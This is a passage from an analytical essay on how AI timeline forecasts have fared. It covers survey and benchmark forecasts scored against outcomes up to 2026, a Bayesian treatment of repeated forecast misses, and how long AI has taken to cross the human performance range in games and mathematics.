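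Gwern harshly criticized AI researchers who did not change their minds, writing that they had no coherent model of progress, could not say which achievements should cause alarm, and learned nothing when their predictions failed. The criticism has some merit, as Yudkowsky's question to the conference speakers had shown three years earlier. But a critic of short timelines could ask Gwern the same question, because the scaling hypothesis did not specify which abilities GPT-3's successors should have by which year.

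In 2022 a forum writer who expected AGI around 2030 tried to estimate how far AI still had to go by looking at GPT-3's limits. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so some division problems are too long for it to do in a single step. Yet it could write working code and keep up a dialogue. The writer inferred that much of what we call intelligence may take less computation than people had assumed, and noted that a model can get around the limit by writing out its intermediate steps. This argument addresses the third step, but as with Deep Blue, one impressive ability can turn out to be easy to achieve while the others stay hard.

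### Three people who shortened their forecasts

Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher interested in robotics, published *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* in August 2020. He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at 95 percent or more of economically valuable work. In 2015 he had estimated a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2045, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. He now moved the 10 percent date to 2035 and the 50 percent date to 2045, and kept the 90 percent date at 2070.

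Part of the change was that Irpan had become less certain, because progress had surprised him too often in both directions. Learning from unlabeled data had improved much faster than he expected, while transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another, had improved more slowly. His old forecast had also put the 10 percent and 50 percent dates only five years apart, which he now considered absurd.

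In 2015 the best systems learned from examples that people had labeled by hand. Irpan compared two studies of scaling and calculated that a model ten times larger would need between 4 and 50 times as much data. If people had to label all of it, human labor would eventually hold the field back. But GPT-3 learned from web text that nobody had labeled. The need for labeling had been a stated reason for expecting a long wait, so this was a fair basis for shortening the forecast. Irpan also raised his estimate of the share of progress that comes from computing power from 50 to 65 percent, reasoning that worldwide demand for chips is a stronger force than the growth of the research community.

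None of this determines how many years to subtract from a forecast. Irpan said that the size of his shift was a gut feeling, and that he had made it before people began playing with GPT-3, which only prompted him to explain it. He also noticed that OpenAI had used similar networks for text, music and pictures, and asked why it shouldn't try combining all three. Five months later DALL-E combined text and pictures, which was more a confirmation than a surprise for someone who had reasoned this way.

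Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had a much more explicit model. Her 2020 report forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with quantities from biology, such as the computation in a human brain, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation. Her median was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent.

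Some of Cotra's reasons came from watching the field. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and she had seen no major counterexample. Others came from thinking further about her own model. In particular, she now pictured a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research, and expected the larger changes to follow from that. Rethinking a model can be a good reason to change a forecast, even if nothing surprising has happened. Readers who treat all ten years of the shift as a measure of how much AI had exceeded expectations are overestimating the evidence.

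Matthew Barnett, who had bet against short timelines in April 2022, changed his mind that December. According to *Updating my AI timelines*, he had thought that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, because a single mistake can ruin everything after it. Using ChatGPT persuaded him that such reasoning was no harder to learn than other things the models were already learning, such as summarizing a document. Barnett had also built a forecasting model that predicted human-level language models by 2030. ChatGPT fitted that forecast quite well, and he wrote that he should perhaps have trusted it.

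A reader asked whether ChatGPT was progress or just revealed what skilled users could already get out of GPT-3. Barnett replied that he had learned from ChatGPT that GPT-3 was stronger than he had thought. He had tried GPT-3 but had been bad at writing prompts, and had often got incoherent dialogue. So at least part of the ability that surprised him existed before ChatGPT came out. Anyone who dated the progress by when they noticed it would have thought that AI had made a big leap in late 2022, and might have projected an equally big one for 2023.

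Barnett had several other reasons. He had underestimated how quickly companies might raise their training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. He had also seen almost everyone else's timelines getting shorter. The last reason is weaker than it looks, as he partly recognized, because the forecasts of people impressed by the same chatbot are not independent. He was forecasting the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30 percent, or something comparably large happens. His new median was 2047, with the most likely year around 2035, and he thought highly capable and dangerous AI could come well before that growth.

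### People who did not move

When Gwern's samples of GPT-3's writing appeared in 2020, one forum reader went from a 50 percent chance of human-level AGI within 40 years to a 50 percent chance within 10. Another felt the same alarm at first but then decided it was mostly unwarranted. GPT-3 was roughly what this reader would have expected after GPT-2, so if it now seemed to justify a shorter timeline, they must have misjudged GPT-2 the year before. The second reader was right to compare the result with what they had already expected. The first reader may also have had good reasons for updating but didn't give any.

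By 2022, a larger group of people had come to expect steady progress. A forum commenter pointed out that the previous two years had gone about as expected for people at leading AI companies, who predicted AGI in the late 2020s. The same was true for Cotra and the researcher Paul Christiano, who had been thinking AGI was about 30 years away. If both groups thought this progress was likely, it could not show which of them was right about the date. They disagreed about how much more progress AGI would require, and GPT-3 and DALL-E did not measure that.

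The comments below Barnett's post include two other people who did not change their AGI forecasts after seeing ChatGPT. One, whose median was already between 2032 and 2042, became more worried that companies would use such models before anyone knew how to make them safe, but saw no reason to expect AGI sooner.

The other commenter had a much longer timeline, with significant weight on "never," and complained that 2022 was nearly over and no GPT model could order a USB stick online. This person thought the models lacked the ability to stay coherent over long tasks and to work across many domains. The commenter said these could be hard barriers, and that a chatbot that did well in short conversations had not overcome them. The commenter was replying to someone who had published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, and who answered that AI would be able to order the USB stick by 2024. The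 commenter expected AI in 2026 to still fail at real-world tasks in much the same way as in 2022. The story's writer said that if 2026 looked roughly as the story described, AGI would be very near.

That exchange is more useful than most of the others because the skeptic named specific obstacles and the two made predictions that would diverge within four years.

### How these forecasts look in December 2026

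The dates Irpan, Cotra and Barnett forecast are all still in the future, so we can't yet judge them. On the intermediate claims, people who expected the methods behind GPT-3 to keep improving have done much better than those who expected a barrier. AI agents now complete long software tasks, and the skeptic was wrong to predict that AI would keep failing at real-world work in 2026. We can't tell from this whether AGI is very near, as the story's author would conclude, because we still lack an estimate of the remaining distance.

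People who shortened their timelines also underestimated what was coming. In 2020 Irpan expected humans to keep debugging and designing software systems for the time being, and thought that giving a next-word predictor any agency would be much harder than it sounded. Both expectations were wrong, and his 10 percent chance of AGI by 2035 looks much too low. Gwern was right that scaling had further to go, but thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race, or even to change the way many organizations did research. A race did follow, and it is a large part of why progress was so fast.

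Companies reached today's systems by enlarging GPT-3 and by also training models on human judgments and with reinforcement learning, much as Brown and colleagues had proposed when they predicted that pure text prediction would hit limits. Gwern's view that GPT-3 was a big part of the picture but not the whole of it has held up. Someone who expected a larger text predictor to become superintelligent with no other changes may still get the date about right, though for a partly mistaken reason.

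If superintelligence arrives by 2030, that will favor a forecaster who gave it a 90 percent chance over one who gave it 30 percent, but only by a likelihood ratio of 3. It will equally favor everyone who said 90 percent, whether they had studied the scaling curves or had just been amazed by an AI-written poem. To tell these people apart, we need to look at what they predicted along the way and whether their reasoning would also have let them lower that probability. Someone who decided in 1997 that Deep Blue meant superintelligence within ten years, and decided the same about GPT-3 in 2020, used the same argument twice, and the first forecast will have been wrong by decades even if the second comes true.

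## What ten years of missed AI forecasts show

Since 2016, several groups have collected dated forecasts about AI, which we can check against what happened. If a forecaster's medians are sound, AI should progress faster than predicted about half the time and slower the other half. A long run of surprises in one direction is therefore evidence that the forecaster is biased. Whether it is also evidence about superintelligence depends on how closely the misses are related, and on whether the same bias affects forecasts of superintelligence, which is a much broader target than the ones people missed.

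### The researcher surveys

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016 Grace emailed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them answered, about a fifth of those she contacted. She asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high school history essay. Each person's answer to a question consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. To get one forecast for the whole group, an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgment calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

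Alexander graded the answers in June 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, as you would expect from an unbiased group. Their median year for the history essay was 2023, which Alexander graded as exactly right. Only one outcome fell outside their 90 percent range. They had been 90 percent sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

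Even then, there were signs that many respondents had not thought hard about their answers. When Grace asked for the year in which AI would have an even chance of passing an image classification test, the median answer was 2020. But when she asked for the chance that AI would pass it by 2026, the median answer was 50 percent, which is inconsistent with the first answer. A change of wording also moved the predicted date for human-level AI by decades.

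Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost identical questions, and 738 researchers answered. This time, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. That doesn't explain the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away.

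Alexander suggests that the researchers seemed to get so much worse in six years because they had probably never been that good. He cites Platt's Law, the observation that people tend to forecast human-level AI about thirty years away, whenever they are asked. People may similarly choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty. If they choose six, they say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then does the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, though the same habit produced both. The milestone dates partly fit this explanation. The median milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, but it would have moved six if people had always given the same number of years.

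Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. That worry is reasonable, but it can't explain why the 2022 forecasts were too late, because too many optimists would have made the dates too early.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016, researchers' median forecast for when AI would prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. By 2022 it was 2037. AI was proving such theorems by 2026, so the first forecast was forty years too late and the second eleven.

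AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents a survey from December 2024. The researchers' median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, although Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. The researchers had again put a hard-sounding task thirty years away, as Platt's Law predicts.

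Other forecasters gave earlier dates for similar questions. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 users gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5 percent chance of it happening before 2030. This question has a stricter condition, since an AI has to work independently and the proof has to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Benchmark contests and the tournament of 2022

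A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a score, so a forecast of a benchmark result is easier to check than a forecast that AI will "write a good essay." In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach by June 2022. Two of the six questions were about language models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of professional and academic subjects, the best score was then 44 percent. The forecasters predicted 57 percent, and the result was 68. On MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics contests, the best score was about 7 percent. The forecasters predicted 13 percent and thought anything above 20 was extremely unlikely, but the result was 50.

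When the forecasters predicted that AI would score 52 percent on MATH by 2025, Steinhardt was surprised and doubted that his own range would have included even 50 percent. AI reached that level three years earlier than the forecasters predicted.

The MATH result came from a single paper on a model called Minerva, published one day before the deadline. Planned Obsolescence notes that the best previously published score was still about 7 percent. If the paper had come out two days later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic, even though they had underestimated how quickly AI was learning mathematics. The result on one benchmark at one deadline can easily mislead us about whether forecasters were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

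Forecasters can also learn. In mid-2022 Steinhardt predicted the scores for the following July, and this time his forecasts were very good. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result at the 66th, somewhat above it.

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of forecasting events such as elections and wars. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that would make others more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate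 overall.

On AI, the experts did better than the superforecasters. They had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to the AI progress that occurred, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7 percent, according to Longterm Wiki. For example, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. A good record on world events evidently doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI.

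In the strangest forecast, both groups thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year, or $180 million about every sixteen hours. A reader of the tournament's report pointed out that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the other participants. That discussion, which was meant to improve the forecasts, seems to have made this one less accurate.

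### The forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how it surveys computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology every month, and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the general public. Its experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. They disagreed a lot, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50 percent or more.

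Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he scored his own forecasts and other people's. The table shows the main forecasts. One of the measures is the time horizon from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long software tasks would take a skilled person, and the time horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time.

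| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most LEAP participants | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
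| METR's 80% time horizon | Todd | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track in October 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most LEAP participants | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were well above the panel's average but still far too low. Only his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 might turn out too high. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who correctly predicted that AI would solve one. In 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy."

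The time horizon forecasts were out of date almost as soon as people made them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The participants answered in April and May 2026, but according to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April. The panel repeated the poker mistake even though it meets every month.

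Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread low scores. When AI doubles its score on a test from 2 to 4 percent, a forecaster can easily see a gain of two points and expect two more. Three more gains of two points would bring the score to 10 percent, but three more doublings would bring it to 32 percent. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

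Todd thinks AI company leaders made the best forecasts. They were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months generally took six to eighteen. He also thinks highly of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that many readers found extreme. Events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

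Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, scored eighteen months of unusually fast progress. The same exercise at the end of 2025 would have given more mixed results. The AI Digest had asked people to forecast AI progress up to that date, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Most of these forecasters already expected human-level AI fairly soon, so they were not a typical group. Some had also seen a strong result on FrontierMath before they answered. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24 percent in December 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025, and that people who answered after seeing this gave much higher numbers.

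### Where AI was slower than people expected

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of missed AI forecasts. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within about five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

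AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts, four of them misses. The misses are Hinton's forecast and the forecasts that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only success is the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, a result that was one of the superforecasters' worst misses.

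The Ledger selects the most prominent public predictions, often from people who want attention or investment. Todd mostly scored median forecasts from panels, whose members have less to gain from a bold forecast. So the two lists can disagree about whether people expect too much or too little of AI, and both be accurate about the forecasters they cover.

The 2016 researchers were too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about language and programming. They expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it still could not in 2023. In 2022, researchers again expected Angry Birds to be the first milestone reached, with a median of 2024. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected order of the milestones in the 2022 survey and the order in which AI reached them. A bias that was the same for every task would not have changed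 the order, so the researchers also misjudged which tasks were easy.

Metaculus also has a mixed early record. Its users were surprised when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional StarCraft player in January 2019, about six months ahead of their forecast, and again when AI learned to program. They were not surprised by AI's results in protein folding or poker. They also expected AI to master the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long and exact series of moves before the player scores any points, but AI still had not met the criteria two and a half years after the date they forecast.

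On the site's best-known question, when the first general AI will arrive, the trend a reader sees can depend on the starting date. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that the forecast was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, and concludes that forecasters are surprised again and again. Alexander follows an easier version of the question from its beginning. That forecast fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about fifteen years for what he calls "approximately no reason," and fell again in April 2022, when Google published PaLM. A reader who starts in 2021 misses that forecasters had also moved the date later.

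Finally, most forecasters predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on the economy or employment, and Todd finds that they were right. Many of the same people also made forecasts about benchmarks at about the same time, and they underestimated AI's scores but not its economic effects.

### Learning from repeated errors

Suppose a forecaster gives median forecasts for five benchmarks, and AI beats all five. AI has a 50 percent chance of beating each median if the forecaster is unbiased, and we assume an 80 percent chance if the forecaster is biased toward slow progress. Before seeing the results, we put the probability that the forecaster is biased at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3.

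If the five results are independent, an unbiased forecaster sees five misses of this kind with probability 0.5⁵, about 3 percent, and a biased one with probability 0.8⁵, about 33 percent. The likelihood ratio is 10.5. It raises the odds from 1 to 3 to about 3.5 to 1, so the forecaster is now 78 percent likely to be biased. The chance that AI will beat this person's next median is

0.78 × 80% + 0.22 × 50% ≈ 73%

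Before the five misses, the figure was 57.5 percent. A run of surprises in one direction is therefore informative, and readers of this forecaster's next benchmark prediction should expect AI to beat it.

Suppose there was an even chance that a single advance decided all five results together, so that AI would beat either every median or none. The probability of five misses is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5⁵, or about 27 percent, for an unbiased forecaster, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 56 percent, for a biased one. The likelihood ratio drops from 10.5 to 2.1, and the probability of bias rises only to 41 percent. If we were certain that one advance had decided all five results, five misses would count as much as one, and the probability of bias would be 35 percent.

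The recent misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Millennium problem all involve mathematics or programming, where a computer or an expert can check an answer. Developers have made models much better in these areas by rewarding them for correct answers. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?*, many people in the industry hoped the gains would spread to messier work, where it is hard to say whether an answer is right. During 2025 it became clear that they were not spreading as hoped. A forecaster who underestimated how well rewarding correct answers would work would have missed all four, so these misses are mostly evidence about that method. The revenue forecasts are more independent, because customers pay for useful work rather than test scores, although better programming is a large part of what they buy.

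People who want to correct for a bias also need to know whether the forecasters have already done so. Steinhardt's second set of predictions was about right, so raising them because the 2021 contest was too low would have made them worse. Alexander generally dislikes such corrections because people on each side of the argument see only the other side's bias. Some say forecasters always fall for hype, so AI will come later than predicted, while others say experts are always blindsided, so it will come sooner. He thinks it is better to leave even bad forecasts alone than to replace hundreds of people's judgment about possible errors with one's own guess. That was good advice in 2023, when the 2016 and 2022 surveys pointed in different directions. It is less convincing for benchmark forecasts now that the errors in Steinhardt's contest, the tournament and LEAP have all been in the same direction.

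### From benchmarks to superintelligence

Correcting forecasts of human-level AI by the amount people were wrong about mathematics gives a date that has already proved wrong. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected to wait about thirty years for a major open problem to be solved, and the wait seems to have been 21 months, about one seventeenth as long. In the autumn of 2023, an earlier group gave a median date of 2047, 24 years away, for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Dividing those 24 years by seventeen puts the arrival of such AI in early 2025, but it didn't arrive then.

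To include this doubt in the worked example, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a forecaster who is biased about benchmarks is equally biased about superintelligence, and that otherwise the superintelligence forecast is unbiased. The chance that superintelligence arrives before the forecaster's median date is then 53 percent with no misses, 55 percent after five related misses, and 59 percent after five independent misses. The 40 percent is a guess, and someone who thinks mathematics and programming are most of what superintelligence requires would put it much higher.

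The misses in benchmark forecasts may carry over only partly to forecasts of superintelligence. Superintelligence covers virtually every cognitive task, so its date depends on the tasks where AI improves most slowly, while the biggest misses were on tasks where it improved fastest. Benchmark forecasts also look only a year or two ahead and use a known scale. A forecast of superintelligence includes the time AI takes to surpass the best humans at everything, and nobody has scored a prediction of how long that takes.

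A miss gives people the most reason to revise a forecast when the forecast depends on the quantity they got wrong. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had a direct reason to move their dates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), because those dates depended on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the speedup was much larger than they had expected.

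## How the choice of target changes the answer

On single tasks, AI has taken from three years to half a century to get from a beginner's level to that of the best humans. Nobody has seen AI get from one task to all of them, so that part of a forecast needs other evidence. When AI does something new, people easily conclude that it will soon do that task better than anyone, and then that it will soon do everything better than anyone.

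### From beginner to champion

In 2020 AI Impacts published case studies of how long AI took to cross the range of human ability. For each task, the researchers counted the years between when a program first matched a human beginner and when one first matched the best humans they had data on. Five of the cases in the table come from those studies, and the sixth, poker, comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a separate project that used the same method.

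| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Limit Texas hold 'em poker | 1997 (above average) | 2015 | 18 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best data because players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts 49 years, from 1957, when a program played at about 800, a beginner's rating, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and Garry Kasparov, the top human, stood at 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, but winning one match does not prove that a player is stronger overall. Using that match as the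 endpoint gives 40 years.

The other starting dates are rougher. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about how good early Go programs were, because they did not play in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956, although it is unclear how well it played. Samuel's program was certainly past beginner level by 1962, so the crossing took more than 30 years in any case. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and gives 21 years although its two dates are 20 years apart. The StarCraft crossing also ends at a high professional level rather than with the world's best player. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had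 come about 13th in that year's championship circuit, and people still argue about whether it could give commands unfairly fast.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports when neural networks passed untrained and trained people at categorizing photographs. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and a person or program gets five guesses at each one's category. To estimate untrained performance, the researchers tested themselves and some friends, five people in all, and found a median error rate of 19 percent. For trained performance, they used the better of two annotators who had studied the categories, and that annotator's error rate was 5.1 percent. A neural network passed the untrained people in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent, and another passed the annotator in 2015 with 4.5 percent.

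### Why the times differ so much

Some of the difference arises because training widens the range of human skill, and people train much more for some tasks than for others. The best chess players are extremely good because many people have devoted their lives to the game, while nobody devotes their life to sorting photographs. If thousands of people had trained to sort photographs since childhood, the best would probably have made fewer mistakes than that one annotator, and AI would have needed longer to catch up. The choice of threshold matters too. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts AI as superhuman on ImageNet only from 2017, when AI made half as many errors as a person.

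The times also depend on when somebody finds a good method. Researchers had worked on image classification for at least 14 years before a program did as well as an untrained person. Then they switched to large neural networks, and three years later AI had passed the trained annotator. Go programs improved gradually for decades until AlphaGo, which also used neural networks, made a big jump. A long crossing may mean that the human range is wide, or only that researchers spent most of that time on methods that didn't work well.

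Computing power matters as well. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates, from games between versions of the chess program Stockfish with different amounts of thinking time, that more computing power explains 30 to 50 percent of the improvement in chess programs over about a decade. Better algorithms explain the rest. Chess programmers mostly had to wait for faster chips, but AI companies can also buy many more chips, so they might cover the same range in much less time.

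I doubt that games are a fair sample. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* says that most of its examples, and the ones it has the most information on, are board games. Games could make AI's progress through the human range look too slow, because human champions train so hard and the programmers usually had small budgets, or too fast, because programs can practice against themselves. I don't know which effect is larger for a task like running a hospital. Still, the six cases rule out the idea that AI always goes from beginner to champion within a year or two.

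Superintelligence also requires being much better than the best human, not just as good. Rybka's lead of 51 rating points over Kasparov in 2006 corresponds to an expected score of about 57 percent. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, against a human record of 2882. If human and machine ratings are comparable, that lead corresponds to an expected score of 98 percent. So chess programs took up to 14 years to go from slightly better than the best human to much better. In Go this took months. The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May.

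### Mathematics from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, GPT-3 got most five-digit sums wrong. Progress over the next few years was not obviously dramatic. In *A beginning for mathematics* (September 2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt recalls that three years earlier AI systems still could not reliably add two numbers.

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected this so soon, but that it did not necessarily mean AI would be good at research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. In February 2026 AI attempted First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research, with mixed results. According to Howlett's *First Proof is AI's toughest math test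 yet. The results are mixed* (2026), the verdict appeared to be that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians."

That verdict did not last long. On May 20, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a finite set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. In June, a group of 30 mathematicians graded AI answers to a second set of First Proof problems. Between them, four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, according to *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026).

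In October, OpenAI released a model's results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model solved 63 percent of them in full and special cases of another 27 percent. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spaced. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

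AI seems to be good at more than searching for counterexamples, which alone would be a narrow skill like Deep Blue's. Only 21 percent of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those by humans over the past decade.

AI took about six years to go from GPT-3's arithmetic to solving open problems better than people. The unit distance result came only ten months after the Olympiad results. Progress was much faster than in the board games, probably in part because companies spent far more money, the models had learned from a huge amount of existing mathematics, and mathematics suits training that rewards correct answers.

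People who saw the Olympiad results in 2025 and concluded that AI would soon do research mathematics were right, and more cautious observers updated too slowly. Olympiad problems and research problems both require long chains of correct reasoning, so progress on one made progress on the other more likely. This example counts against a general policy of ignoring surprises. But the Olympiad results were much weaker evidence of when a robot could fix a sink.

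Mathematics is not a typical task either. We are discussing it because AI got good at it so quickly, which makes six years a poor estimate of the usual time. Solving problems is also only part of what mathematicians do, and it doesn't change the rest of the world right away. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once people understood them.

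### Is the human range narrow?

Yudkowsky argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that people think of intelligence too narrowly, as a scale from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, he put the two humans at almost the same point. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) applied this to forecasting, and warned against timelines that treat the step from mouse to chimpanzee as about equal to the step from an ordinary person to Einstein. Bostrom drew a similar picture in *Superintelligence*, and thought that building a machine as smart as the village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human.

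If this is right, an AI that seems merely competent should alarm us, because it has nearly finished the journey. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. All human brains have nearly the same design.
2. So the smartest and least smart humans are close together on any objective scale of intelligence.
3. So an AI developer needs little extra work to get from one to the other.
4. So AI will cross the human range quickly.

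Human brains have nearly the same design. Yudkowsky pointed out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that any genetic differences between them are minor.

But people with similar brains can perform very differently. AI Impacts mentions a year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for college students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. It also cites a 1957 study in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Some of these differences come from training and motivation rather than from how well a brain works. A commenter in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* quotes an experiment from the 1960s on how many trials it took to learn a task. Chimpanzees needed 1,310, children aged four to six needed 760, and the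 best humans needed 138. The difference in trials between the children and the best humans was about the same as between the chimpanzees and the children. As a ratio, the gap was much larger, since the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, and the chimpanzees needed 1.7 times as many as the children. This experiment doesn't suggest that humans are bunched together, though it is only one old study and it tested young children rather than the least capable adults.

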